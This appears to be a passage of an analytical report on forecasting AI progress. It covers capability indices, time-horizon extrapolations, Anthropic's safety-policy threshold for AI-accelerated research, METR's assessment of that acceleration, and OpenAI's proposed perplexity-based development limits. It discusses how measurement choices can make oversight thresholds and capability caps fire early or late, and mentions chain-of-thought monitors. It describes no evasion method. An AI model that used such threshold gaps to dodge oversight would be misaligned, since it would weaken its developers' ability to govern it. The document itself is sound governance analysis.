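The one published forecast of the score is based on the abilities AI still lacks rather than on a straight line. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, then consider what kind of advance each missing ability needs. They expect ordinary engineering to supply nearly all of these abilities, but think memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from experience, would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who is also an author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a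 company releases a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, Khoja reports being more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models.

The straight line through the totals reaches 95% in August 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. The argument from bottlenecks is still better, because people can dispute it one ability at a time. Khoja and Hiscott also suggest that a system may be only as strong as its weakest part, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on that measure.

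### From points to hours after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported its score on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Earlier Claude models' scores had followed a straight line, and Mythos scored well above it. Anthropic's slopes imply that progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

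*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post from that spring, converts these ratios into time horizons. The horizon had been doubling about every three months, and the speed-up would shorten that to between 0.7 and 1.6 months. At the fastest rate, the horizon would double 2.86 times in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, rising from 12 hours to 87. If it then doubled every month, it would pass 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The post describes all of these numbers as extremely uncertain, monthly doublings as unlikely and Mythos as probably an outlier.

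Other conversions of the same jump give much lower figures. The author read a gain of about eight points off Anthropic's chart. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about six months, or two doublings, which gives a horizon of 48 hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, if it holds for the AECI, gives 36 hours. All three figures assume that a point corresponds to as many doublings above the old record as below it.

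An update to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports METR's later estimate that an early version of Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR declined to be more precise because only five of its 228 tasks take that long. At an 80% success rate, the horizon grew from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 186 minutes for the early version of Mythos. That is a factor of 2.7, whereas 2.86 doublings would have meant 7.3. The final version of Mythos may have been stronger, but Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

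The public index does not suggest monthly doublings since then either. Even its fast climb from June to November 2026, at 27 points a year, corresponds to one doubling about every ten weeks under Epoch's rule.

### Time horizon and the automated coder

The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development published in April 2025. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated the time horizon an AI would need to be a superhuman programmer and when AI would reach it.

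The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same approach with a slightly weaker target, an Automated Coder that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The forecaster first guesses what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Extending METR's trend then shows how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency) an AI system needs to reach that horizon. Finally, the forecasting model simulates how fast effective compute will grow, including how shortages of chips or researchers can slow that growth and how AI help with research can speed it up.

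The date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effort as the last. The table illustrates this for a model with a five-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes four months. It compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10% at each doubling.

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 20 months | 16 months |
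| One working year (2,000 hours) | 35 months | 24 months |
| 100 working years | 61 months | 32 months |
| Longer than any task | never | 40 months |

The last figure is the sum of an infinite series. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took, all the doublings together take d/(1 − q) months, which here is 4/0.1 = 40. The faster-than-exponential trend reaches any horizon within that time, so the forecaster's choice of horizon matters less. The same trend would be a straight line on a scale where each doubling counts for 10% less than the last, so a forecaster who assumes this trend is choosing a spacing for horizons that nobody has observed.

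In the actual model, the assumption is about effective compute instead of calendar time, but it has a similar effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, found that switching to an exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The exponential trend gave 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the one number that controls this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

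The AI Futures Project defends the faster trend by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The group defines a system's horizon as the task length above which a company would do better to hire a human, so such a system would have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last, because a model that can find and fix its own mistakes can keep working indefinitely. The post argues that this has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check.

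A reader objected to the AI Futures Project that even a superintelligence is a finite system, whose horizon might grow from 10 years to 100 to 1,000 without ever becoming infinite. The project conceded that exponential trends are generally much more common, but argued that this one should be an exception. The two sides partly mean different things by a horizon. It can be infinite if it means the task length at which a human becomes the better choice, but not if it means the longest task a system can finish. Kokotajlo therefore doubts that the required horizon should stay the same when the trend changes, so the five-year delay isn't purely an effect of the curve.

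Horizons have been doubling more quickly since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against reading this as evidence for the faster trend. He argued that other benchmarks had also sped up, though there was no theoretical reason for them to head for infinity, and that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning at a pace they could not sustain.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group had become less confident in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. They therefore added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

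Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

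The required level matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Using the uplift of 32 implied by the group's full model, instead of 20, would delay the date by less than four months. Uncertainty about the present level matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's experimental results, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 in an informal poll. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 today puts the date in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. More experiments could narrow that range, but no experiment on today's models can show what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

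The shape of the trend still matters. If uplift itself grew by a constant percentage from the same starting level and speed, it would reach 20 about a year later, in May 2029. The estimate of the doubling time also depends on an index. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. Because Mythos was above the long-term AECI trend, Lifland and colleagues replaced its release date with the later date on which the trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the estimated doubling time to 3.5 months. If the index's units were spaced differently, a straight trend line would give a different date and doubling time.

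*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses the ECI directly to forecast revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the authors extend this trend to guess how much the company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power goes to customers, and that it may not stay exponential in ECI points. Their model also assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, at any level. In Ho and colleagues' data, that number differed between families of Llama models.

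All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. The methods also share one simulation of how effective compute will grow. If development goes as fast as is technically feasible, the forecasters' overall median dates still differ by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

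METR's simpler model does without both time horizons and capability indices. It predicts the share of AI research that AI can automate:

share automated = σ(v(ln E − ln H))

Here E is effective compute, H is the amount at which AI can automate half of the work, and v sets how quickly the share rises. The measure has natural end points at 0% and 100%, but the spacing between them is uncertain. The plausible values of v, which the note describes as educated guesses, imply that going from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The two things that delay it most are a low v and research becoming harder as software improves.

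### How earlier forecasts have done

Straight-line forecasts have mostly been too slow since 2024. The version of Ho and colleagues' projection that included older models predicted a record score of about 177 in October 2028, and Claude Fable 5.2 came within about three points of that almost two years early. For time horizons, where the straight line is on a logarithmic scale, Cotra notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for Mythos was already at least 16 hours that spring.

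Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that the time horizon would double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Counting from GPT-5, that pace gives a horizon of about six hours in April 2026, below the bottom of METR's interval for Mythos.

Faster-than-exponential forecasts have instead overestimated the speed of progress. The *AI 2027* forecast, at its median settings, put the superhuman coder in January 2027. In August 2026, its authors judged that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Their December 2025 model, which used a different method, had already moved the milestone to December 2031. Only about one year of that five-year delay came from new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow. About two years came from expecting AI to speed up its own development less, partly because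 the old model had contained a bug. The rest came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need.

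## Can a safety threshold rest on the ratio of two index slopes?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that ties safety measures to the pace of progress. In 2026 the company and its outside reviewers judged whether it had reached the threshold partly by comparing slopes on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. A forecaster who misjudges the spacing of an index gets a wrong date and can correct it when new scores come out, but a company with this kind of threshold has to judge the pace of progress as it happens.

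### What counts as double the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research.

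The second route has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. There must also be a plausible case that automated research, and not just extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

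Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline pace. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double the pace would multiply effective compute by about 81, because two normal years give 9 × 9.

The example treats equal multiples of effective compute as equal progress. Index slopes agree with this measure only if a ninefold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points at every level. In Ho and colleagues' data, the same increase in compute added about one and a half times as much capability in the first family of Llama models as in Llama 3.1. If the compute needed to gain a point on Anthropic's index had risen in the same proportion, a slope ratio of 1.5 in points would be 2.2 in effective compute.

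The threshold also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic earlier described it as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The current text also replaces 2018–2024 with the fastest extended pace without much AI help. On Epoch AI's public index, doubling the pace from before April 2024 would take about 17 points a year, while doubling the pace since then would take 31.

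Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development, systematically test its models' alignment, and produce risk reports with outside review. It isn't obliged to stop training. It also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them unilaterally.

### The first test, on Claude Mythos Preview

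In April 2026, Anthropic used index slopes to look for such an acceleration for the first time, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. It calculated the AECI from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks linked the two collections.

To estimate the trend, Anthropic used each model's best configuration and left out models that didn't set a new company record. It then fitted two straight lines, placing the break at each of the last three models before Mythos in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, lists the slopes in points per year.

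| Where the new trend begins | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The choice of breakpoint hardly affects the earlier slope, but it does affect the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, a single new model released two months later determines the later slope.

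Two of the three ratios reached 2, yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold. It accepted that the trend had bent upwards but, after interviewing the people involved, attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research is confidential.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, the slope up to Mythos reflects help from earlier models, whereas the threshold also concerns what Mythos might do for its successors. Second, staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Third, when Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were smaller or less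 independent than they first seemed.

The measurement was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic computed the error bars from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how the results vary when some benchmarks are dropped, but not how they would vary with a different curve, because every refit uses the same logistic curve.

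Even the baseline changed in Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, which put the slope through Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7. To be double the baseline, the later slope would have to reach about 27 points a year instead of 31. A refit can change the later slope as well, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is wide enough to decide a close case.

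### METR's assessment

A much fuller test came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's staff had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its researchers. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try those models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). They could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it.

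METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
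| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its trend could be the better guide to real progress.

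The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. This qualification is easy to miss in news coverage. Chan and Huamani (2026) began their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by writing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, and mentioned the type of task only later.

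METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Bot Mutiny adds that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

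Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. The withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The AECI trend is therefore the most prominent public evidence, though METR didn't rely on it alone.

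### What others built on the estimate

Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply AI alone raises the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives 1.8 if the causes add, or 2^0.8 = 1.74 if they multiply, so 1.7 is reasonable. The update put real progress about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

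All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than stop using its automated ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change.

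The forecast from one of their methods depends heavily on the ratio. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive, had given a chance below 4% that AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters now kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. When they also required a multiple of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. If the true overall ratio were METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, with the same 80% credited to AI, the multiple to match would be about 1.3, which would select a quite different set of futures.

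Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One used ECI points directly. Lifland and colleagues inferred that recent points had each added more to the speed of software research than earlier points did, and extended that increase in a straight line. This gave December 2027 if staff reports of the speed-up are accurate, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. A wider spacing at the top of the index would change both the number of points still to come and the apparent effect of each.

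*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's statements in the prospectus for its sale of shares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and said it had not based this determination on observations of current models.

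In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not place that model over the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner points out that an expectation can be useful here because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research has produced a model. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

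### How close is 1.9 to 2?

Whether an index slope has doubled depends on the relative worth of earlier and later points. The break-even unit ratio shows when a speed-up disappears. The same calculation with 2 as the target shows when an estimate crosses the threshold:

required worth of a later point = 2 ÷ slope ratio

| Estimate | Slope ratio | Change in the later points' worth that brings it to 2 |
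|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 5% more |
| METR, bottom of the interval | 1.5 | 33% more |
| METR, top of the interval | 2.8 | 29% less |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 43% more |
| Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 8% more |
| Mythos Preview, break at Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | None |
| Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 53% less |

METR's central estimate therefore crosses the threshold if points in the later range represent, on average, 5% more progress than points in the earlier range. The AECI trend rose by roughly 24 points during the baseline period and by about 29 in the year after it, so the midpoints of the two ranges are about 27 points apart. Over that distance, the difference reaches 5% if each point represents only 0.2% more progress than the one below it.

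No available data could rule out a drift of 0.2% per point. The convex and concave scales change by about 4% per point, twenty times as much, and they fit the benchmark results as well as the published ECI does.

The conclusion that Anthropic's progress sped up at all is much more robust. For a ratio of 1.9 to fall to 1, each point would have to be worth about 2.4% less than the one below it. This is possible, since the concave scale shrinks the unit that much, but the shrinkage would have to be large and sustained.

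A dispute over the public wording of Anthropic's August risk report also concerned a small difference. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

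METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A rise of 1.5% would turn 1.97 into 2, and nobody measures research progress that precisely.

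Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The policy's wording partly supports this conclusion. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling plausibly linked to AI, so an estimate of about two can qualify without proof that the true value is above two. It is harder to show that the current pace is twice the fastest pace reached without significant AI help. If factors other than AI drove part of the late-2025 acceleration, some of that faster pace may belong in the baseline.

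### A steeper line or a single jump?

People also disagree about which models belong in the trend and how many straight lines to draw through them. For *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version has a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrive, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before. The ratio is 1.69 if the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, on the theory that researchers need time to make use of a new model.

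Separating a one-time jump from the rest of a gain lowers the ratio. By METR's estimate, Anthropic gained about 29 points in a year, compared with about 15 per year before that. If five of the 29 came from a single jump, the other 24 would be only about 1.6 times the earlier yearly gain. The company would have the same models either way, but the policy's test is whether a continuing trend would bring even greater acceleration, and one jump is no reason to expect another.

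Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the later points for public models could fit a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Adding the unreleased models rules this out and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that METR's data count against a jump alone, but finds that a jump plus a smaller change in slope fits them quite well.

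Leaving out the Mythos models reverses the result, because the line through the recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, more than twice METR's baseline. dprkay notes that this can't continue for long while the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29 points a year, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. The Opus models may be catching up by being trained on Mythos's outputs. One product line can therefore improve quickly while the company's best models advance more slowly.

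These objections concern the selection of models and the shape of the fitted trend, so they would remain even if everyone agreed that index points were equal steps. A different spacing could change the size of the jump or the slope ratio, but no smooth respacing can turn a jump into a continuous line.

The gap between METR's two estimates, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, is also mainly due to selection. If both trends covered roughly the same ranges of scores before and after October 2025, respacing would multiply both ratios by about the same factor, and Anthropic would have sped up about 1.36 times as much as the field on any spacing. Even if a shrinking unit accounted for the field's entire 1.4, Anthropic's ratio would still be about 1.36.

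Other doubts do concern spacing. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so fewer of them can show how far apart the strongest models are. dprkay suggests that index trends may tend to form straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models. If benchmark writers kept adding tests just too hard for current models, the measured pace might depend partly on how they spaced those tests.

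Hiring belongs to neither group, because it would leave the measured doubling intact but weaken the case for attributing it to AI. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned new staff as a cause, and one called it the largest.

### Why "two years of progress in one" still needs units

Anthropic's definition seems to avoid the problem of spacing because it refers to years of progress rather than points, and a year is the same length at every level of the index. The comparison would use the dates on which the old trend would have reached last year's level and today's level. If those dates are at least two years apart and the company covered the distance in one year, it has doubled its pace.

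For levels that the old trend reached, this works however the scale's units are spaced, just as it does when two developers are timed over the same range of scores. But Anthropic's old trend ended when the new one began, in about October 2025. Estimating when it would have reached the October 2026 level requires extrapolating beyond its data, and the result depends on the spacing.

The table below extends the old trend from October 2025 on each of the three scales used earlier. Each line starts at the old rate of 15.3 points a year and must rise 29 points, the amount Anthropic gained by October 2026. The calculation treats AECI points as about the same size as ECI points.

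| Scale on which the old pace continues | Date it reaches the level of October 2026 | Years of old progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2027 | 1.9 |
| Convex | Mid-2029 | 3.7 |
| Concave | November 2026 | 1.1 |

On the concave scale, the old trend would have reached the same level only a month later. On the convex scale, Anthropic made nearly four years of progress in one year. All three calculations use the same scores and count progress in years.

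The concave line can't be right for long, because it reaches an infinite score in spring 2027. But milder bends still change the estimate of the company's progress. In one year, it made as much progress as it would have made in 1.6 years at the old rate if each point is worth 1% less than the one below it, or in 2.2 years if each is worth 1% more.

Unlike an ordinary forecast, a projection of what the old trend would have produced without AI's help can never be checked when its date arrives. Anthropic's models of September 2027 will reflect only what happened with that help. More scores from the accelerated period will make the later slope more certain, but they won't establish where the earlier line would have gone.

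Measuring progress in effective compute, the quantity in Anthropic's own example, would partly avoid this problem. Researchers could train models with the methods of October 2025 on increasing amounts of compute to find how much those methods need to match a newer model's score. Respacing the index wouldn't affect the result, because the models compared have equal scores. The result would also be in the policy's own unit. At the frontier, though, the old methods might need many times more compute than the original training run, and researchers would then have to extrapolate again from smaller models.

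Another developer could serve as a comparison if it had passed through the same scores without much help from AI. But Anthropic's competitors also use AI in their research and can learn from what Anthropic publishes, so a clean comparison is unlikely to exist.

### Evidence besides the index

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also provided metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress as well, and these might come closest to testing the threshold in terms of effective compute. Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimated pace is above or below two.

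The public can instead work from reports of how much AI helps researchers. Staff at Anthropic informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. Cotra estimates how large the speed-up would have to be for overall progress to double. Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth had not accelerated, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to about ten times today, close to the 12 times that staff report.

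Other estimates convert labour into progress at quite different rates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making employees four times as fast at everything would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's calculation for Mythos Preview implied that doubling the rate of progress would require speeding up labour roughly 40 times. The table extends each estimate by assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of the labour speed-up.

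| Basis of the conversion | Speed-up needed to double progress | Progress at a speed-up of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 6 times | 2.7 times as fast |
| Cotra | About 10 times | 2.1 times as fast |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times | 1.6 times as fast |

None of these figures depends on the spacing of an index, yet some are below two and others above it, and they cover much of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. They are also calculated from a number that people may report inaccurately. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it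 already could, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so within three months of work on the software around it.

The other evidence therefore supports a substantial acceleration, with AI as a likely cause, but doesn't estimate its size more precisely than the index does. The geometric midpoint of METR's range is almost exactly two. A company that waited until the whole range was above two would act only after a much larger acceleration, while one that acted as soon as two seemed plausible would accept some false alarms. Since Anthropic's response consists mainly of security work, monitoring and reporting, a false alarm seems less harmful than acting late.

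Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. All three slope ratios for Mythos Preview would have exceeded a trigger of 1.5 in April 2026, seven months before the company announced that it had met the actual threshold. Anthropic would still have had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI.

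## Can AI development be limited by the level or speed of a measured score?

Crossing Anthropic's pace threshold leads to more security and monitoring, but the company may keep training stronger models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a stricter limit, under which AI companies would agree not to go beyond a measured level until they could monitor their models better. A draft bill in the US Congress would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. An ordinal scale is enough for a limit on level, but not for a limit on speed, which needs equal units.

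### What each kind of limit assumes

Suppose a rule forbids models with an ECI score above 190. If someone changes the spacing between scores but keeps their order, and converts the limit in the same way, the rule forbids the same models. The rule still depends on the index ranking models correctly for the danger in question, and on a good reason for choosing 190.

Limiting a score's rise to 14 points a year requires a stronger assumption than limiting its level, because each point must represent the same amount of progress. On the convex scale used earlier, each point is worth about 4.3% more than the one below it, so a developer that gained the full 14 points every year would make 1.8 times as much progress each year as the year before. On the concave scale, it would make only 0.56 times as much. The benchmark results fit both scales, so they can't show whether the cap would loosen or tighten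 over time.

Evenly spaced limits have a similar weakness. A regulator might set limits at 180, 190, 200 and 210 and require better safeguards before developers pass each one. The table gives the size of each step relative to the one from 180 to 190.

| Step | Published ECI | Convex | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 to 190 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 190 to 200 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| 200 to 210 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.43 |

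The regulator can enforce these limits without assuming equal units, because each is a limit on level. Choosing the limits may require that assumption. An official who picks 200 because the step from 180 to 190 was manageable is assuming that the step from 190 to 200 will be equally manageable. The assumption is unnecessary if the official has a separate reason for each level.

Whether a safety margin requires equal units depends on its purpose. If models become dangerous at 190, a regulator might set the limit at 185 to allow for measurement error. A rule against any model with more than a 5% chance of being above 190 also allows for that error, but it needs only an ordinal scale, because changing the spacing between scores doesn't change that probability. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI gives a score of 147.1 and a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so the chance that its capability lies above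 148.5 is about 5%. A margin for unexpected jumps is harder to justify. Five points may have been enough for past jumps around 150, but using the same margin at 190 assumes that the units are equal.

### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error also called pretraining loss, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. It argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data, and that progress in prediction should therefore be a good guide to progress in AI.

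OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. It tested base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants.

overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists the main values. The right-hand column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token, meaning a word or word fragment.

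| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Window where OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that period, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks current tests may miss them. Pachocki also expects it to become harder to audit how well models are aligned. In response, Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. The industry would then agree on the next limit.

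Limits of this kind only require a measure that ranks models in the right order, but it is hard to decide where to set them. The 0.68–0.70 window is extrapolated from recent progress. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), commented that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

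### Seven times faster, in units of loss

OpenAI's figures also suggested a sharp change of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the series for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR puts it between about four and ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the window of 0.68–0.70 at the later rate, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

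Changing the spacing of the units could not easily turn this speed-up into a slowdown. The break-even unit ratio is 0.14 (1/7.1), so a unit of the later falls in loss would have to be worth less than about a seventh as much as a unit of the earlier ones. The size of the speed-up does depend on the spacing, however, so these figures don't establish that progress became seven times as fast.

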